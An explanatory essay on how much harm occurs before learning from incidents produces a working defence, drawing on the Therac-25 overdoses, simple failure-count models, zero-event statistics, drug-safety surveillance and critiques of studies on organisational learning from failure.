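# How much harm must occur before learning from incidents starts to work

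## How learning from incidents works and where its first cost arises

Learning from incidents means using past failures to prevent later ones. An airline, hospital or software company finds out what went wrong and changes something to make the same failure less likely. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits much of aviation's safety record to analysing and archiving accidents, and he founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, on that model. The first harm arises because somebody has to experience a failure before anybody can learn from it. How large that harm is and how much of it testing could prevent are mostly empirical questions, but whether it is fair to the people who suffer it is a moral question.

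An *incident* is an event in which a system's failure did harm. A *near miss* is a failure that could have done harm but did not. Usage varies. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) counts near misses as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI incidents", which did harm, from "AI hazards", which might, and statutes draw the line elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary among the field's unsettled questions. The narrow meaning is useful for discussing how much harm learning involves, because it distinguishes lessons learned after someone was harmed from those learned without harm.

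A *failure mode* is one distinct way in which a system goes wrong. A brake that sticks in freezing weather is one failure mode, however many crashes it causes. A *reactive safety regime* is one in which people build defences mainly after incidents have shown the need for them. *First-occurrence harm* is all the harm a failure mode does from its first appearance until a defence against it works, including harm from repeat incidents.

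### From a failure to a working defence

Learning from an incident takes seven steps. A failure happens, someone notices that something is wrong, and someone attributes the problem to the system rather than to chance, the victim or the operator. Someone then reports it to people who can act. They find the cause and make a fix, and the fix reaches everywhere the system is used.

Harm continues through every step of learning from an incident. Suppose a product is used ten million times a day and fails once in a million uses, or about ten times a day. Until someone notices, nobody counts these failures. While it is unclear whether the product is responsible, the people affected know that something happened to them, but they may go back to the same system or seek help for the wrong problem. While a report is on its way, one site may have stopped using the product, but the others are still using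 it. During the search for a cause, the product keeps failing ten times a day for as long as it stays in service. Once a fix exists, only people who lack it are still at risk, from a failure that somebody already understands. If the whole sequence takes a month, the product fails about 300 times. Pausing use at any step stops the failures, but also stops whatever good the product was doing.

The early steps determine the *recognition probability*, the chance that someone notices a given failure, attributes it correctly and reports it to a person who can act. The later steps make up most of the *response lag*, the time between recognising enough incidents to act and having a working defence in use.

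The early steps, detecting and reporting incidents, are particularly hard with AI products. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many consequential AI failures look like ordinary, plausible output, and that some also weaken the human checks that would have caught them. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is. There is some evidence that automatic detection misses incidents. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the production incidents. McGregor also observes that a company's candid record of harms may become evidence against it in court, which gives the firms best placed to understand a failure a reason not to write it down.

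Organisations also lose lessons after the report. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed 303 Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors about four stages of learning. The share who thought their organisation performed a stage well fell from 65% for investigating to 60% for planning a response, 51% for carrying it out and 38% for evaluating it. Multiplying the four gives under 8%, and Drupsteen and colleagues conclude that organisations use less than a tenth of their potential to learn. That figure is probably too low as an estimate of the share of organisations that do all four stages well. Multiplying assumes that performance at each stage is independent of the others, but the survey answers tended to be positively correlated. If the same organisations did well throughout, the share could be as high as 38%. The percentages are also based on respondents' opinions, not on measured performance.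 Even at 38%, most organisations would fall short in at least one stage. Respondents most often named evaluation (20%) and reporting (19%) as the main bottleneck.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had a commercial version ready in late 1982 and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from regulators' files, lawsuits and letters.

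X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times stronger than electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and the machine was dangerous if the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only that AECL notify it before sale and show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Leveson and Turner describe the agency as "basically reactive to problems".

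A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are later estimates, and rough ones.

| Date and clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | Step at which the warning was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm | Attribution, then reporting |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November | Finding the cause |
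| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Chronic ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Attribution |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; death after five months | Finding the cause |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Death after three weeks | Getting the fix to every clinic |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April | Not lost: routine use stopped |

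The patient at Marietta noticed the burn at once and told the technician that the machine had caused it, but the technician replied that this was impossible. Her doctors at first attributed the reddening to her disease or a normal reaction and kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. The hospital physicist, Tim Still, was suspicious. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. AECL's quality manager later recalled "some rather odd questions" from Still. Nobody at AECL investigated, even when the patient's lawsuit reached the company in November.

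US rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990. A congressional audit that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If that figure is right, more than a hundred such events occurred for each one the FDA heard about. The share for deaths alone may have been higher, because the figure also includes minor malfunctions.

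The Hamilton overdose, seven weeks later, did reach the manufacturer and the regulators. AECL's staff could not reproduce the fault and blamed a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Its letter to American clinics did not mention that a patient had been hurt. A consultant to the clinic had recommended a better remedy, an independent position sensor, in September 1985. In November the Canadian radiation bureau also asked for one, and for dose faults to end treatment outright. At the time, operators could clear such a fault with one key and continue treatment, up to five times. AECL cut the limit to three and did not fit the sensor. It is unclear whether the sensor alone would have prevented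 all four later overdoses.

The mistaken fix then made the next warning harder to recognise. Leveson and Turner recount that when a Yakima patient developed striped burns in December, the staff looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad. AECL wrote back that its machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that, after an improvement of five orders of magnitude, the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They recorded the cause as unknown.

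At Tyler an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software missed corrections made within about eight seconds, so the turntable and the beam settings no longer matched. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, as she always did when the machine paused, and the patient received a second shot while he was trying to get up. The audio monitor was broken and the video display was unplugged. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but didn't reproduce the fault, and the physicist says they told him they knew of no other overexposures. The clinic put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient.

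This time the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, shut the machine down immediately and worked through the keystrokes with the operator until the malfunction recurred. Fast typing triggered it, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until he explained how fast they had to type. Ten months had passed since Marietta, but finding this cause took a couple of days once someone assumed that the machine was at fault and asked the operator what she had done.

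Patients remained in danger after the cause was known. AECL wrote to clinics telling them to disable the cursor key, but the FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard. On May 2, 1986, the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of correction, which went through five revisions while clinics kept treating patients. In January 1987, a different coding error caused an overdose at Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the software skipped its check of the turntable. According to AECL's quality manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose, but nobody had yet installed them. In February, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use, and that advice remained in effect until August.

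There had also been warnings that harmed no one. On a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to practise. Leveson and Turner report that after the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same software error, which the older machine's protective circuits had made harmless. For years, nobody had known that the blown fuses were near misses.

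The case also shows that the size of first-occurrence harm depends on how broadly one defines the failure mode. The typing error accounts for two overdoses. The counter error accounts for one, or two if an FDA official was right that it also caused the Hamilton accident. The evidence does not identify an error for the others. If the failure mode is instead defined as a machine that lets any single software error release a dangerous beam, it covers all six overdoses. The broader definition is more useful because it points to a defence that covers errors nobody has found yet. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting each flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe. The lesson was slow to spread beyond this product. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced standard hardware safeguards in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

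### Three questions that people run together

"How much harm does it take to learn?" can mean three things, and the Therac-25 gives a different answer to each.

Learning from incidents depends partly on how many failures it takes to notice a problem. At Marietta it took one, because the injury was severe and the patient could describe it. Even when one failure is enough, the wait for a rare failure can be long, because it depends on the failure rate and the amount of use. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

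Another question is how much harm must occur before an institution acts. AECL changed the wrong part of the machine after two overdoses. The FDA declared the machine defective after five and sought a halt to routine use after six. The count of five overstates how much harm the agency tolerated because, as far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported the Marietta overdose to it until after the Tyler accidents. The agency acted about three weeks after the Texas health department told it about Tyler.

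Patients' protection depended on when and where they were treated. Six patients were harmed, while those treated after August 1987 benefited from new hardware protection. The Vancouver clinic had added its own safety interlock, which AECL called redundant, but patients elsewhere did not have it.

An improvement in one respect may not help in the others. A dose sensor that could not saturate would have made the overdoses obvious to operators, but it would not have required hospitals to report them. A reporting requirement might have brought the FDA in sooner, but it would not have prevented the first patient's burns.

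People use three methods to try to learn the lesson with less of this harm. A *staged rollout* releases a system to a small group first, and to larger groups only if no serious problem appears. A *simulated failure* is one that people cause on purpose in a test, replay or drill, as Hager did at Tyler with a measuring instrument in place of a patient. A *synthetic incident* is an artificial record or example of a failure, either invented or generated from real incidents, that developers use to build or train a defence.

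## How many failures it takes to notice and fix a fault

Four quantities give a rough estimate of how many failures occur before a defence works. Let L be the number of failures a day, d the recognition probability, k the number of recognised incidents that people need before they act, and T the response lag in days. If people recognise each failure with probability d, it takes k/d failures on average for them to recognise k. Another L × T failures occur while they find the cause and put a fix in place. The expected total is:

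k/d + L × T

This model is only an illustration. It assumes that failures occur independently at a steady rate, that the product stays in use, and that the first fix works.

The product described earlier fails ten times a day, so L is 10. Suppose that people recognise one failure in ten, need five recognised incidents before they act, and then take two weeks to put a fix into use. They recognise the fifth incident after 50 failures on average, which takes five days, and 140 more failures occur during the two weeks, for a total of 190. With chance variation alone, the actual number would usually be between 140 and 240.

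Waiting for several incidents is reasonable when the harm could have another cause, because people often misjudge single cases. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had received a placebo (*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*). Analysts who screen for drug side effects usually require at least three reports, and sometimes five, before they flag a possible link, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

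A recognition probability of one in ten is also realistic, at least for medicine. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often doctors report side effects. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives their median estimate as 94% of reactions unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. That puts d between 0.02 and 0.18. Even severe reactions can go mostly unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. These studies could count only detected reactions, so the true recognition probability may be even lower.

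The table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Failures before people act | Failures during the lag | Total | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 140 | 190 | 19 |
| Lag of 7 days instead of 14 | 50 | 70 | 120 | 12 |
| One recognised incident is enough | 10 | 140 | 150 | 15 |
| People recognise 20% of failures | 25 | 140 | 165 | 16.5 |
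| People recognise 2% of failures | 250 | 140 | 390 | 39 |
| One failure every ten days | 50 | 1.4 | about 51 | 514 |

The number of failures before people act does not depend on how often the product fails. A fault that causes one failure every ten days harms as many people before anyone acts as a fault that causes ten a day, but it takes a hundred times as long to do so. The number of failures during the lag rises with the failure rate. With these values of k, d and T, the two terms are equal at about 3.6 failures a day. Above that rate, most of the harm occurs during the lag, so faster repair prevents more of it than better reporting does, and the reverse is true below that rate. A staged rollout reduces the number of failures during the lag by keeping L low while the first incidents come in.

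### Growing use, clusters and failed fixes

Use of a new product often grows quickly. Growth doesn't change the average number of failures before people act, which is still 50, but it increases the number that occur during the lag. If use doubles every week, the fifth recognised incident arrives after about four days instead of five. By then the product is failing about 15 times a day, and about 450 more failures occur during the two-week lag. The total rises from 190 to about 500.

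Failures also come in clusters, as when one bad update affects many customers at once. Suppose that the ten daily failures all come from a single event, which people either notice or miss as a whole, with the same one-in-ten chance. If they want to notice five events before they act, they need 50 events. That means 500 failures over 50 days before they act, and 640 in total. The total falls to about 217 if each of the ten victims has an independent one-in-ten chance of being heard and one report is enough to reveal the whole event, because people then notice 65% of events. Clustering therefore does most damage when the victims share a reason for staying silent, such as a failure that none of them can see.

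Clusters also make public records harder to interpret. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under a single title. Neither kind of count gives a reliable value for k.

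If each fix has a 50% chance of doing nothing, and a failed fix means starting again from the beginning, the expected total doubles to 380. That may be optimistic, because a failed fix can also lower the recognition probability, as it did with the Therac-25.

After a partial fix, failures are rarer, but it takes just as many of them to show that the problem persists. If the fix removes nine failures in ten, the product still fails once a day. People who again need five recognised incidents must wait through another 50 failures, which now takes seven weeks. Another 14 occur during the second lag, bringing the total to 254.

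### When no failure has occurred

A record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If a product fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n uses without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

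In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give the rule for series of more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

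For the product with ten million daily uses, a tester would need three million uses without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Customers reach that number of uses in about seven hours, and at a rate of one in a million the product would still fail about ten times a day. A test of 100,000 uses would miss a one-in-a-million failure about 90% of the time. To learn about behaviour too rare to show up in their tests, developers have to extrapolate, which requires further assumptions.

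The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the test resembles real use. If testers recognise only one failure in ten, the limit is ten times as high, or 30/n, and they need 30 million uses instead of three million to show the same limit. Even when both assumptions hold, 3/n is a pessimistic limit on the failure rate, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits, so a safety case that adds up twenty will overstate the risk.

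### Harms that also happen without the system

Some harms, such as radiation burns, have only one plausible cause. Others, such as heart attacks and depression, happen with or without a given product, so a single case is weak evidence that the product contributed. Some AI harms are of this second kind. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* mentions dependence, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems, which build up slowly and rarely produce a single event that someone could report. The only evidence of such a harm may be that an existing problem becomes more common.

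How large must that number be before a rise stands out? Let E be the number of cases that would have occurred anyway among the people using the product, and f the fractional rise that the product causes. The excess is then f × E cases. Counts of independent events vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √E. For the excess to reach z standard deviations, f × E must be at least z√E, so E must be at least (z/f)². The number of extra people harmed by that point is f × E, or:

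z²/f

With z = 2, a common threshold, a 20% rise becomes detectable when E reaches 100, after 20 extra cases. A 5% rise becomes detectable when E reaches 1,600, after 80 extra cases. So when a product raises a risk only slightly, it takes far more users to detect the effect, and more people are harmed first.

These figures are minimums. With exactly the minimum number of extra cases, monitors have only about an even chance of detecting the rise, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many. If monitors hear of only one case in ten, the true excess is ten times what they count, or 200 people for the 20% rise.

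Monitors who check data repeatedly also need a stricter threshold, because each check could raise a false alarm. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated the exact effect for continuous monitoring of drugs and vaccines, with a 5% overall chance of a false alarm. When surveillance runs long enough to be almost certain of detecting the rise, a doubling of risk triggers an alarm after about 9 expected cases on average, and a 50% rise after about 30, compared with 4 and 16 under the simple formula. Repeated checking therefore about doubles the harm that occurs before an alarm, at least for rises of this size.

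Kulldorff and Silva also found that not raising an alarm on the first one or two cases can make detection faster. If a single early case can trigger an alarm, the threshold at every later stage must be high to keep false alarms rare. In one of their designs, requiring three cases before an alarm reduced the average time to detect a doubled risk from 6.96 to 6.62 expected cases, and raised the chance of detecting it from 92.1% to 93.6%. The gain is small, but it means that a k of three or four isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

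Regulators sometimes act on very few cases because the background rate is low. In April 2021 the US agencies CDC and FDA (2021) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reported cases among more than 6.8 million doses. The patients had clots in the veins that drain the brain together with low platelet counts, a combination so rare that six cases stood out.

The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of a common disease. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports that David Graham of the FDA and colleagues found a 34% higher chance of coronary heart disease among its users than among people taking similar drugs. They estimated that it may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases. The formula gives about 12 extra cases as the number needed to detect a 34% rise. Doubling that for repeated checks and multiplying by ten for missed cases gives about 240. Detecting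 the rise that early would have required reliable records and a good comparison group from the start, but statistics alone cannot explain a gap of several hundredfold. Most of the harm must have come from how long people took to make the comparison and act on it.

More data does not help if the expected number of cases is wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx. Doctors are more likely to choose these drugs for patients at risk of stomach bleeding. Such patients bleed more often than others whatever they take, so the drugs can seem to cause bleeding when they do not. An error of 10% in the expected number can hide a true rise of 5% or create a false one.

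### How fast a system improves as people fix its faults

A new system usually has many faults, each with its own failure rate. As people use the system, they tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults mostly cause failures rarely. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, use this pattern to put an upper bound on the failure rate that remains after a given amount of use, without needing to know how often any individual fault causes a failure.

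Take one fault that causes λ failures per hour of use. The chance that it causes none in t hours, and so escapes notice, is e^(−λt). It can cause later failures only if it has escaped, so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is small for a frequent fault, which people have almost certainly found, and also small for a very rare one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. If the system started with N faults, the expected failure rate after t hours is at most:

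N/(et)

With 100 initial faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/2,718, or about 0.037 failures per hour (one every 27 hours).

The limit is inversely proportional to use, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as much use. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a target of one failure per billion hours. With a single initial fault, the formula requires up to 368 million hours of earlier operation, or about four years of continuous running on 10,000 machines. They call these worst-case figures, and the actual time is shorter if the faults' failure rates vary widely.

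The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures;
- people use the system in the same way throughout;
- no two faults cause the same failure, so their rates simply add up;
- people detect and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.

The last assumption is the least realistic, but it is easy to relax. If people recognise and correct a fault on only one in ten of its failures, the limit becomes ten times as high, or 0.37 per hour in the example. Somebody must also estimate N before the faults are known, and Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is hard to be sure the estimate is accurate. The limit applies to the expected rate, so a system can exceed it by chance.

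A change in how a product is used can suddenly push its failure rate above the limit. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop compares the limit with field records of a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch. Its reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because it moved from field trials to full operation. He also gives the example of a tiny program with two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users then split their runs equally between the two, the limit on the failure rate rises about seventeenfold. Bad fixes and smaller changes in use produce a saw-tooth pattern, although the limit should still hold over longer periods. A long record with early users may therefore be a poor guide to the product's reliability for people who later use it differently.

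### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

An organisation can also use its incident record to estimate how much it has yet to learn. If it has sorted n incidents into failure modes, and s of those modes have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident belongs to a new mode is about s/n. For example, with 200 incidents and 12 modes that have occurred once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

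If we treat one of the 200 incidents, picked at random, as the next to arrive, it is new only if none of the other 199 shares its mode. That is true of 12 of the 200.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software releases. They simulated a program with 20 equally common faults. After 25 encounters with faults, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of a new fault averaged 27.7%. After 50 encounters, the figures were 8.1% and 7.7%. The estimate is slightly too high on average, but with 25 encounters it reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. The guaranteed margin of error for small records is very wide, though typical errors are smaller. A formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes from earlier work gives a 95% margin of 36 percentage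 points either way for 200 incidents, and about five for 10,000.

The record must count every encounter with a fault, including repeats. Developers often list each fault only once, which makes the estimate, s/n, always 100%. Unreported incidents make the estimate too low, since it describes the next incident to be recorded rather than the next to happen. The estimate also applies only to the current version of the product, because once developers repair a fault that used to stop many users, those users can encounter faults they couldn't reach before.

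*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for deciding when to stop testing an AI system. A developer who keeps checking an ordinary estimate and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run. This method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid, with 95% confidence, however often the developer checks. It works like a series of bets that this chance is below some threshold. A session with no new kind of failure wins money, a new kind of failure loses money, and large enough winnings are strong evidence that the chance is below the threshold.

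The researchers tried the method on 5,001 sessions in which coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, had worked for real users. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories. At the start, when every failure was new, the chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. It fell slowly, and the method needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to certify that it was below 10%. At 10%, about two out of three failing sessions would still involve a category nobody had seen before. The result depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories, just as the Therac-25 can be counted as having one failure mode or several.

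Li and colleagues could reduce the number of carefully checked labels to 896 by having a cheaper automatic labeller do most of the labelling, but they needed 8,943 sessions to do so. Their method also treats all new failures alike, whether the agent misnames a file or deletes a database. They note that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited harm.

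## When organisations learn from failures and when they do not

The estimate k/d + L × T assumes that people act once they have recognised k incidents, and that their action helps. Researchers have tested this by checking whether organisations that launch rockets, surgeons and hospitals perform better after failures. Their results conflict, and much of the evidence for learning comes from a statistical method that can indicate learning where there is none.

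### Rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published the best-known study in 2010. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they reviewed more than 4,600 orbital launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but Madsen and Desai found little sign of learning from success.

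Lessons from failure also seemed to last longer. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages are based on how quickly the statistical link between past launches and later results faded, not on tests of what engineers remembered.

The size of the failure mattered too, and organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow it up. A few months later foam broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. Only after this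 did NASA suspend flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

### Heart surgeons

Two studies of heart surgeons reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether people learn from their own failures. Both counted a patient's death as a failure.

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years as they took up a new form of bypass surgery in which the heart keeps beating. They analysed 6,516 operations and adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and changes over time. A surgeon's results got worse as deaths among his or her own patients accumulated. They improved as the surgeon's own successes accumulated, and also after deaths among colleagues' patients at the same hospital.

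An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's own failures was associated with an estimated 76% worse performance, while the same increase in colleagues' failures was associated with an estimated 37.5% improvement. The evidence about colleagues was weaker, since the result was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect.

KC and colleagues suggest that people look for lessons only in other people's failures, because they blame those on mistakes and their own on circumstances. They acknowledge that their study design cannot confirm this explanation. They found no point within the range of their data at which the effect of a surgeon's own failures reversed.

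Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park found a turning point in their 2024 study of 307 Californian surgeons. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, reports that the study covered 133 hospitals between 2003 and 2018. An earlier version appears in Park's *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare* (2023). Park related the number of patient deaths each surgeon had accumulated at a hospital to the survival of that surgeon's patients there in the next two-year period, adjusting for how ill those patients were. Survival improved as deaths accumulated, then levelled off and declined.

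Park argues that each patient's death offers something new to learn, but repeated deaths wear down the surgeon's motivation to learn it. One surgeon said in an interview that "a few negative events could be learning opportunities", but that more would make them feel unqualified. Surgeons with elite training, a certified qualification or a job mainly in patient care reached the turning point later. Deaths among colleagues' patients produced no turning point, which fits this explanation because other people's failures should be less discouraging.

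Park's reported coefficients place the turning point at roughly 22 to 27 deaths, with older deaths counting for less. Few surgeons came near that number, as the average in the data was 4.6 and the maximum about 37. Park reports that the curve remained after excluding extreme cases, but a turning point so far from the average is still a weak basis for a rule about when people stop learning. The finding also concerns individuals, who may give up for reasons that do not apply to a whole organisation.

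### How random data can seem to show learning

Bennett and Snyder (2017) noted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that statistical studies often found that organisations learned from failure, while researchers who watched organisations at work usually found that they did not. In one study they cite, hospitals failed to learn from the everyday problems their nurses encountered. Executives told the management researcher Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as if they did, and many therefore went unreported.

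Many of the statistical studies use the number of an organisation's earlier successes and the number of its earlier failures to try to predict whether its next attempt will fail. If more earlier failures go with a lower chance of failing again, the researchers conclude that the organisation has learned.

We can see what is wrong with this by rolling a die twelve times and counting a one as a failure. The chance of failure is one in six on every roll, and a die cannot learn. Suppose ones come up on the fourth and tenth rolls.

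| Earlier failures | Rolls | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 1 | 5 to 10 | Five successes, then a failure |
| 2 | 11 and 12 | Two successes |

If rolls are grouped by the number of earlier failures, any failure is the last roll in its group, because the next roll has one more earlier failure. The total of successes is highest for the group at that point, so successes seem to make failure more likely when earlier failures are held constant. But failures did not rise steadily over the twelve rolls, even though successes kept accumulating. The regression can fit both facts only by offsetting the growing total of successes with the total of failures, its only other variable, so earlier failures appear to protect against failure.

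An ordinary linear regression on these twelve rolls estimates that each earlier success raises the chance of failure by 17 percentage points and that each earlier failure lowers it by 73. For an organisation, the same estimates would suggest that it learns a great deal from failure and becomes complacent after success. The distortion is extreme because the sample is tiny, but Bennett and Snyder found the same pattern in simulated series of 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure.

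A second problem makes the false result look reliable. A run of good or bad luck stays in a running total permanently, so the usual tests of statistical significance don't work properly with such data. They should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but in Bennett and Snyder's simulations they did so about half the time.

Bennett and Snyder then analysed records of American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. They first applied the usual method to 41,704 transplants at centres whose full history they could follow, but assigned the deaths at random. Centres seemed to learn even from these randomly assigned deaths. With the real deaths, the apparent learning was highly significant but only half as large. An analyst who had seen only the real data would probably have reported that transplant centres learn from failure.

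To avoid both problems, Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only the failures in a small, fixed number of recent attempts. In simulations, this method detected learning when they had built it in and not otherwise. They applied it to about 111,600 transplants at 154 centres. If a patient had died within a day of surgery, the next patient at that centre was more likely to die within a day. The risk rose by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of just over 1%, although the estimate was imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants generally made no difference.

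This is good evidence against rapid learning, but weaker evidence against slow learning. The average interval between transplants was about nine days, so ten transplants cover roughly three months. The test could miss improvement at a centre that took a year to change its procedures. It would also miss a lesson that spread to every centre at once, and the records identify centres, not surgeons. Bennett and Snyder say that their results do not rule out learning from failure.

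### Which findings this weakens

The critique is most damaging to the launch study. Madsen and Desai counted earlier successes and failures and found that failures helped while successes did not. The method tends to produce a similar pattern from random data. Madsen and Desai gave older launches less weight, which may have reduced the problem, so the finding could still be right. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches. They list studies of railway and airline accidents that used similar methods, and urge caution about those too.

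KC and colleagues' finding that surgeons' own failures were harmful is harder to dismiss, because the bias makes failures look helpful. Their finding about the failures of a surgeon's colleagues avoids this bias, since the surgeon's own result does not change the colleagues' total. The problem with significance tests may still apply to that second finding, and the evidence for it was weak to begin with.

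Park knew of the critique and tried to avoid it. The analysis gives older deaths less weight, and it adjusts for a surgeon's operations at all hospitals instead of successes at the same hospital. A test for the significance problem did not detect it. However, in almost a quarter of the observations the surgeon worked at only one hospital, so total operations and successes there may be nearly the same. The results also resemble those from the die. Accumulated operations have no clear effect on survival until deaths are added to the model. Surgeons then seem to get worse with more operations and better with more deaths.

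Another problem is that Park compares surgeons with their own average over only four or five periods. An unusually bad period lowers that average, so the ordinary periods that follow look like improvement. Park reports similar results from a model that allows for the effect of past performance, which eases this concern somewhat. On balance, though, the initial rise in Park's curve is doubtful, and so is any turning point calculated from it.

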